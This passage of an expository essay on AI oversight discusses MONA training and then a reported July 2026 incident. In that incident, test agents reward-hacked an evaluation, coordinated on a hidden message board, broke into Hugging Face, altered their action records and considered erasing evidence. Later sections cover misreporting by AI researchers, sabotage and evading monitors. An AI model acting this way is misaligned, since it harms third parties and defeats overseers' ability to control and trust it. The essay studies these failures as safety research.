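Whether to accept strange steps then depends on how much harm the bad ones do. Imagine 100 steps that the overseer doesn't understand, of which 95 gain 1 point each and five are tricks. If each trick loses 10 points, accepting all 100 steps gains 45 points. If each trick loses 100 points, accepting them all loses 405 points, and refusing them all would be better. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar argument without numbers. They thought that the AI systems of early 2025 could do only limited harm, so they did not recommend MONA for them. They proposed it for systems far more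 capable than people.

MONA allows an AI to take steps the overseer wouldn't have thought of, because recognising a good idea is often easier than having one. Farquhar and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If the approval for each step correctly measures how well an expert would do by taking over afterwards, the AI will do at least as well as the expert. For example, the expert might choose a step that leads to a final score of 6, without noticing another step from which they could have reached 8. An AI trained with MONA would choose the better step. But the proof assumes that the approval reflects the 8, and an overseer might not see a step's value, as the experts at first didn't with move 37.

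An overseer could ask the AI to explain a move like that one before rating it. The explanation might keep the overseer from rejecting some good steps, but it also gives the AI a chance to persuade the overseer that a bad step is good.

### Deception within a single step

MONA still rewards an AI for making its next step look better than it is. In the cluster example, the AI could describe the obscure setting as a way to make the network faster. If the overseer believed this and gave the setting a 7, MONA would reinforce it. The misleading answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment were also single steps, so MONA would not have prevented them.

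Farquhar and colleagues found a single-step trick in their own programming environment, where the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This wasn't the best strategy overall, but only because the reward penalised long programs.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step tricks are usually less dangerous than multi-step ones. The AI has fewer ways to cheat in one step, and it can't use earlier steps to bring about a situation that the overseer has never seen. Developers can also choose how large a step is, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately. For a system much more capable than people, that step might have to be very small, and nobody knows how small.

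Rewarding small steps would help against some of the plans that worried Christiano, such as the email that secretly asks an attacker for help. The overseer might approve that email, but they would rate an honest email that looked equally useful just as highly. Under MONA, the reward doesn't depend on what the attacker does later. Training would therefore give the AI no reason to prefer the email with the hidden request, unless the attacker could raise the reward for that same step.

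This removes one incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A series of steps that each look best to the overseer could still happen to end in a false result. Like the influence-seeking policies Christiano described, the AI might also have acquired long-term goals of its own and choose approved steps that serve them. In their blog post *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this a reasonable concern, though they don't think it will necessarily happen.

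A reader of the post worried that an AI would learn to please its overseer without getting anything done. In reply, one of the researchers imagined an AI booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu page, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking link. The AI would waste some time but still book the table. The researcher also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which seemed safe and should prevent many simple mistakes. This is a reasonable answer for weak systems whose mistakes are visible and reversible, but it gives little evidence about systems that can mislead their overseers.

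### How the overseer forms a judgement

An overseer who struggles to judge a step might run a trial to see how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by giving each summary to an untrained copy of the model, letting the copy make the decision, and using the copy's score as the approval. The copy never changed, so it couldn't learn a code. But the model in training learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Using results as approval brought the cheating back, even though the training was still myopic.

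Better forecasts can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer sets up a prediction market, where people bet on how well each summary will score. Traders who notice the slanted tone will correctly bet on a high score, but they have no reason to mention that the model is cheating. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to score well. Farquhar and colleagues think the safest overseers approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. However, this rule would exclude many good plans that the overseer could recognise but not carry out, so they expect that asking how useful the step would be if the AI continued will often be better.

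*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test what happens when the approval is imperfect. In data released by the original team, the AI cheated in 91.5 percent of games after ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a score from two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to intended behaviour, the other estimated the chance that it belonged to cheating, and the score was the difference between the two. In the best run, the AI never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of games.

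This leaves open whether learned approval is safe or useful. An AI that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, as Heath acknowledges. The best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might have improved the AI's performance or taught it to cheat. Most settings also had only one run. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of approval the same amount of training and repeat each run several times.

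### Whether developers would choose it

Developers may prefer to train on outcomes if that produces better results. Ought expected strong pressure to do so, because developers can almost always improve a system's score on a measure by training the whole system to raise it. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced earlier, more structured ones.

Rating steps doesn't always reduce performance. OpenAI reported that process supervision did better than outcome supervision in mathematics. But people can usually follow the steps in those solutions, so rewarding only the steps they endorsed probably reduced performance little, if at all.

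Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 to improve their monitoring before resorting to MONA, except when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They imagine an AI that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. Developers penalise the AI whenever a scanner detects the harmful code. Ordinary training might then teach the AI to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, the AI should not learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer.

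The reader who worried about an AI pleasing its judges also asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked so well. One of the researchers answered that companies don't always act in their own interest, that MONA often lowers the score developers can see, and that there was little serious reward hacking to prevent at the time. The team had tried more realistic tasks early in the project, but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. They expected that this had since become easier, but the core team had moved on to other work. Their experiments therefore don't show how much MONA would lower performance on tasks that weren't designed to be easy to cheat.

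## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: agents whose plan was noticed late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went to great lengths to cheat on a real evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its employees wrote the investigation with one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

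### A test with impossible tasks

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each of its 898 tasks identifies a weakness in a program, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other.

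Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, or 22 percent, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Stuck agents looked for another way to pass, and some found they could leave messages in a service that supplied software to all of them. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

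The agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat that gave them the flag for any task without the required attack. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They spent the next few days trying to make a stolen flag look legitimate, and many hoped that Hugging Face's servers held information about how the scorer worked.

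OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the stolen flag would have been enough. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

### From the first signs to the explanation

OpenAI's technical report gives the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board during training, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
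| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advise that it can continue |
| 4–6 July | Agents' activity causes an outage. Staff find that someone has taken administrator control of the software service, and they rebuild it, which erases the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
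| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The alert on 19 July concerned later activity that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face login details in the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken those same details. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack itself, because it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

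### Why people missed it

Hugging Face could see what had happened on its own servers, and it later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but it lacked the evidence to identify which model they used or who was running them.

OpenAI had the evidence but mostly did not examine it. The agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read such text, but mainly when its own staff used models for coding, not in research runs like these. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which is plausible given how explicit the agents were. However, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve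 how well the monitoring recognises this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

On three occasions, people examined part of the evidence and underestimated it. The team that saw the message board in late May did not set off a wider response. On 27 June, staff worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the software service to exchange messages, but decided they did not need to stop the run. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the outage did not know about the message board or realise why communication between the agents mattered.

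This was a failure of understanding, but a more ordinary one than Christiano had in mind. OpenAI's staff could understand what the agents had done to the software service and fixed the fault within two days, but they treated it as a security problem and missed what it implied about the agents' behaviour. Rebuilding the service erased the messages, but not what the research model had learned while training with the earlier message board available. The new board appeared two days after the rebuild.

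Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says, more mildly, that in hindsight some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' wording seems fair for 27 June, when staff saw what was happening and let it continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

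### Comparison with the planner

Unlike Christiano's planner, the agents had no predicted video, and an automatic scorer rather than people judged their work. Most of the premises of his argument can still be compared with what happened.

His first premise is that the AI understands the world better than its evaluators do. The agents found software weaknesses nobody had known about, but they misunderstood how their own test worked. An AI can therefore be very good at gaining access to computers and still misjudge what will raise its score.

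The agents gained influence. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, obtained administrator-level access to a group of its computers, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also helped each other. Christiano's second premise requires a gain that evaluators cannot see or understand, but OpenAI could have seen much of this one by reading the agents' reasoning.

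His third premise, that the influence is enough for sensor tampering, held only in part. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR studied, about 7 percent, an agent had made the record of its actions show something that had not happened. All the cases METR found were small tests. Agents that had already seen a stolen flag also wanted to erase the evidence, but METR found no sign that any had done so by 13 July.

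The fourth premise is that a fake earns a higher rating than any real result. This is true when a task is impossible, because honest work can only fail and any flag the scorer accepts is an improvement. But the attack on Hugging Face could not improve on a pass that the agents could already get. The attack was aimed at the score, yet neither report identifies a score that it changed. METR did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, and many agents stopped suddenly early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish.

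The last premise is that the search finds a tampering plan, and the message board made this much more likely. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a useful trick, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents would discover it would be 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 percent, and that agent could then tell all the others. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only help the rest, which a planner maximising its own rating would not do. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

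### What training had rewarded

The attack took place during an evaluation, but OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly explored parts of their environment they were not supposed to use.

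This resembles the robot hand case, except that an automatic check replaced the human evaluator. The check could confirm that the copy matched the original but could not show how the agent had produced it, so training reinforced the cheating along with the result. METR's investigation did not cover training, so this part of the explanation comes only from OpenAI.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software from its public coding product and found that the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall to less than 1 percent of its previous level. In the runs OpenAI tested, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

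### The dispute about motive

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's technical report still gives finding solutions as the main motive, but METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

METR had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several reasons.

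| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 percent of them was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 percent it was to find solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. It warns that the two motives were often hard to separate, because another agent's record might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it.

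A better argument for METR's view is that many agents were already sure their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to expect a real solution. OpenAI partly agrees, writing in its blog post that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of their beliefs about the grader, days after they had found the correct flag. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in emphasis.

The third row of the table matters more for Christiano's concerns. The planner gains only as much influence as its fake requires, whereas many of these agents wanted access that might be useful for almost anything. In their reasoning, they still treated access as a means to an end, mostly passing the test or helping other agents pass it. This reasoning does not show that they valued influence for its own sake.

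Neither report suggests that the agents set out to harm Hugging Face, but many knew that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

### Reading the record afterwards

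The SmartVault's evaluators need a reporter to find out what the model knows, but in this attack the agents had written down much of what they knew. Their reasoning was terse but mostly readable, although METR was sometimes unsure what a passage meant. The agents worked hard to alter the record of their actions, yet seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, even though it would have exposed them to any scorer that read it. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought. If so, a developer that penalised models for incriminating thoughts might teach them to stop writing those thoughts down.

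The investigators had six days at OpenAI. They received the message board and transcripts covering, by their estimate, a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on it, but they could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. The agreed questions did not include whether similar incidents had occurred or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

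Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators gave the reading to AI assistants, as amplification proposes. The assistants used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was hard to check. One assistant missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another described an agent submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another assistant to review the case, it replied that the description might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

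The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

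## AI-written alignment research: judging work that has no quick check

METR's investigators could check their AI assistants' claims against records of an attack that had already happened. Developers deciding whether an unreleased AI system is safe have no such records, so they have to rely on alignment research, which is work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Some developers hope to let AI do more and more of this research.

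In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-written alignment research could lead developers to release a dangerous system because convincing research wrongly suggests that it is safe. They argue that this could happen even if no AI sabotages the research, through honest mistakes that reviewers can't find. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute and includes Geoffrey Irving, who also led the original work on debate.

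### Judgements without a clear test

In one plan, an AI model and human researchers study the AI model's successor. They combine their findings into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, developers release the new model, which then helps assess its own successor.

Some of this work has a clear test. Suppose researchers train a small model to lie about certain topics, and build a detector that catches 95 percent of its lies. Anyone can rerun the code and check the figure. But someone also has to decide what the result implies about a much larger model that nobody trained to lie, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues call this a fuzzy task. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement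 is systematically wrong, because extra reviewers would tend to make the same mistake.

Scientists have often misjudged research in this way. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct their mistake because they could keep testing the idea. Developers may not get that chance with an overconfident safety assessment, because they could release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

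Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that people tend to miss, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Reviewers will also have far more work to read, and some of it may depend on concepts they can't follow.

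Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks 29 percent of the time. People caught these cases, and many are still fairly easy to catch, so the figures don't show that models can avoid detection.

### Splitting the work into parts

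Amplification and debate both try to turn a hard judgement into easier ones, but some of the parts may still be fuzzy. One part of a safety assessment might be judging how much the experiment on the small lying model matters for the new one. A debate could narrow the disagreement to that question and still leave the judge without a good way to answer it. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research.

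Developers could instead train an AI on a related task with known answers and hope the skill carries over. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better test. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the AI may only learn to predict their flawed results. Developers would also have to judge the new test to find out whether the skill carried over, which is what they were trying to avoid.

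### Errors that happen together

Even if reviewers judge every part correctly, they still have to combine the answers. Suppose a safety assessment relies on four findings, any one of which would be enough to show that the new model is safe if it were right. Each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

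or one in 10,000. But if all four depend on a single assumption, and are wrong exactly when it is, the chance is one in ten. The assessment would then understate the risk by a factor of 1,000, although it gave the right probability for every finding.

The assumption can cause trouble even if it explains only some of the errors. In the middle column below, there is only a 1 percent chance of a flaw that makes every finding wrong, and the remaining errors are independent.

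| Number of findings | Chance all are wrong, if independent | With a 1% chance of a shared flaw | If one flaw causes every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

If findings may share a flaw, having ten instead of four adds little evidence, but it makes an assessment that ignores the possible flaw look much stronger. This matters because AI systems can produce findings quickly and cheaply.

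Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. Reviewers may notice that two papers use the same technique, but other connections are harder to see, such as the training that copies of one model share or the biases that human reviewers share. Checking the papers in pairs isn't always enough. Suppose three findings are each wrong half the time, and knowing whether one is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is, but the number of wrong findings is always odd. All three are then wrong a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if they were fully independent.

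Asking an AI to pick out the few most important papers would make the findings easier to combine, but reviewers would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training an AI to produce a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Developers could score these studies by how well another AI can predict the original conclusions from them. People could then check this smaller set more carefully, although a flaw shared by all the original research might carry over into the new studies.

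### Is checking easier than producing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues that people could let AI produce most alignment research and spend their own time checking it. He bases much of his optimism on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation". For example, it is easier to see who is winning a football match than to play well, and to compare phones than to build one. Many mathematical puzzles are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check.

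His evidence from research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Writing a NeurIPS paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. Some of that agreement happens by chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Committees can also agree because they share a mistaken belief.

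Leike admits that checking work isn't always easier than producing it. For example, it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Checking is also harder when the author is trying to deceive the checker. Someone can plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If code might be too dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw by reading it. But he points out that if alignment research were no easier to check than to produce, human researchers would struggle too, because someone who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked.

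John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, objected to an earlier version of this plan in the online discussion of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He argued that choosing proposals because they look promising to a reviewer also rewards those that fool the reviewer. Only a small fraction of the possible ten-page documents that look like good proposals are good, he reasoned, because each extra complicated requirement rules out most of the remaining documents. Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2^200 proposals look promising and 2^100 of them are correct, a promising proposal picked at random has a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct.

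Paul Christiano replied that the same count would apply to proposals written by people. He thought it more useful to imagine delegating the work to people who don't care whether it is right. If the review were short, they would find it easier to fool the reviewer than to do good work. But with a long review and well-informed critics, he expected good work to quickly become easier. Wentworth answered that people can examine the thinking behind their own proposals, and that faking a whole line of thought is harder for a person than faking the result. An AI may think so differently from us that it finds a fake explanation easier to produce than a true one we could follow.

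They also disagreed about which fields are easy to judge. Christiano thinks recognising good work is much easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, and that the difference is much smaller in fields that depend on complicated judgements. He places alignment in between, with some kinds of research much easier to check than others. Wentworth thinks checking is easy in those three fields because researchers there have found precise definitions of what they study, which alignment still lacks. Christiano replied that even such definitions are easier to recognise than to find.

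Cryptography partly supports both of them. Another commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption method, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning what makes encryption secure. Nobody has proved that AES is secure. Today's experts may be able to check a new design fairly quickly, but only because researchers spent decades learning how.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of plans to build superhuman AI, is much more pessimistic. As Christiano describes his view in that discussion, any AI smart enough to help with alignment will be smart enough that it is trying to kill us. Christiano finds this unconvincing and says Yudkowsky hasn't really explained it. Yudkowsky argues more specifically, in a comment on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, that nobody could verify a clever way of giving an AI human values by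 testing it on AIs too weak to kill us if it failed. He also compares today's optimists with alchemists, who greatly overestimated their progress because nobody had the authority to correct them. The comparison shows why agreement among researchers is weak evidence when they can't test their conclusions, though it doesn't show that current research is wrong.

Leike's position in the 2022 discussion was fairly close to Christiano's. He thought people alone were unlikely to reliably reject every bad proposal, but he was optimistic that people with AI assistants could. Rejecting some good proposals would matter less, because an AI can produce more.

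### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics shows how much a reliable test can help. A program can check every step of a proof written in the formal language Lean, whereas other people have to check a proof written in ordinary language.

How persuasive a proof sounds doesn't affect whether Lean accepts it, so readers of a checked proof mainly need to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem the author claims to have proved. A specialist checking a proof in ordinary language has to follow the argument and may miss a convincing mistake. Bowkis and colleagues list convincing but false proofs among the errors that AI models already make. The theorem is precise in both cases, but no one has a similarly precise statement of "the next model is safe" for a program to check. Lean could verify a calculation in a safety assessment, but not whether the calculation applies to the model.

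Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model resists a harmful request. Ordinary experimental science involves more judgement, but researchers can make and test predictions. People evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, mostly by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith expects a great deal of alignment research to be about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology. But he considers a safety assessment at least partly conceptual, because someone has to fit different kinds of evidence together.

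### A test of AI researchers

The best results so far come from work that aims to improve a measurable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, released by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each behaviour, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared their scores.

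The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.85 would close 75 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Closing 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another would give 30 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give 50. They rejected methods that clearly damaged performance on three tests of general ability, and hid one safety benchmark from the AI researchers.

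The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the behaviour, and improved on the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then compared them with 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The best AI method outperformed the human ideas on all seven. Giving the AI researchers a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

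In Anthropic's summary, the AI researchers closed 85 percent of the gap for deception and the human researchers closed 20 percent, but this compares the best AI method with the average human idea. The best AI method did only 20 percent better than the best human idea. The human researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the AI researchers tried about 150 methods for each behaviour. Because the scores are noisy, the highest of 150 will also tend to exceed that method's true performance. Chen and colleagues say the human and AI results aren't directly comparable.

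They also acknowledge that a benchmark, not a fallible person, decided whether each method worked. So the study shows that AI can do useful alignment research when success is easy to measure, but it doesn't test the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe. People still had to judge whether the benchmarks measured the right thing. Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

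An AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the AI researchers' work. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8, the model doing the research, still tends to reveal them in its reasoning. But the monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it could have had the same blind spots.

### Testing whether people understand the research

Reviewers also need to know what the AI did. Bodkin and colleagues found that review comments fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, even for code with no sign of AI use. But people still formally reviewed about 80 percent of those changes, so counting reviews would have missed the decline. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it.

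Independent auditors would choose an experiment or a change to an AI system, study it, and then call in the researchers responsible at short notice. The meeting would resemble an oral exam and last up to about 90 minutes. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They would need to understand the design, the code and their decisions thoroughly, and the results well. For each important point, at least one of them would have to know the answer.

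If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a team could lose its right to release anything, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals would not be punished, which should reduce the temptation to cheat.

A company wouldn't need to audit everything. If people failed to understand a quarter of its research, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one failure, since 1 − 0.75^17 is about 0.99. If they failed to understand only 5 percent, the same chance would require 90 audits. Auditors could find problems sooner by choosing work that had received little human attention.

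Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried these audits yet. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it, and competition could push companies to weaken the standard. The audits also wouldn't require anyone to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field already understands, which makes them practical but leaves out much of what a safety assessment needs to establish. Researchers could pass an audit while relying on a false assumption shared by their whole field, just as a 19th-century physicist could have passed an oral exam on the aether. Audits would be better at finding shared flaws if the auditors asked which assumptions the findings had in common and what would happen if each were false.

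### Letting each model help check the next

Under the most optimistic plan, people would check a model they understand, use it to help check a slightly more capable one, and repeat, so they would never have to judge a far more capable AI by themselves. A commenter on Hubinger's essay compared this to mathematical induction, which proves a first case and then shows that each case implies the next. He considered Claude 3 Opus a good first case. He added that a new model is less capable than the previous one for most of its training, so developers can instil good values early and try to preserve them.

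Anthropic has tested something like a single step by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods. The best used only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but Anthropic again used benchmarks to measure success, and the weaker model didn't have to judge whether the stronger one was hiding anything. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported an earlier study in which Claude looked for better ways to use weak models to train stronger ones.

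Hubinger calls using AI for alignment research "a very good plan" but thinks people still need to work on the hard parts themselves. So far, people can usually check what a model did by reading the record of its work. When models become too capable for that, researchers will no longer have the correct answers they now use to find and fix mistakes. Developers also have to align the AI that does the research before they can rely on it, which may require solving some of the problems they wanted it to solve. If they haven't worked on those problems, they won't know what to ask for or how to tell whether the AI is doing well. They may also be in a race that leaves the AI too little time to do the research.

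He also doubts that the steps will stay small. He thinks AI progress is exponential, so each model may be further ahead of the last and harder to check. Whether progress is exponential depends on the measure. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but ratings based on how often one model beats another have grown more steadily. Christiano's proposed supervisor, which shares a network with the planner, was one attempt to avoid such a gap.

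Hubinger worries most about sabotage. A misaligned model that couldn't take over the world itself could still pass on its goals if developers used it to help build the next model, leaving the takeover to a more capable successor. An honest model could cause a milder version of this problem by passing on a blind spot, which each later model would then have when it checked the next.

Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He would start with experimental research, which people are better at checking, and use large amounts of it to test ways of checking conceptual research. For example, AI systems could try out many forms of oversight or study what happens inside other models. Evidence about how an AI works could help people decide whether to trust research they can't fully judge, much as they trust the work of a colleague they know to be careful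 and honest.

The plan becomes circular if building the first trustworthy AI researcher takes a lot of conceptual work by AI, because nobody would yet have good reason to trust the systems doing that work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it won't take that much. He also worries that developers may not give the work enough time, staff or computing power, and he thinks restraint in developing more capable AI is extremely important even if AI can do much of the research.
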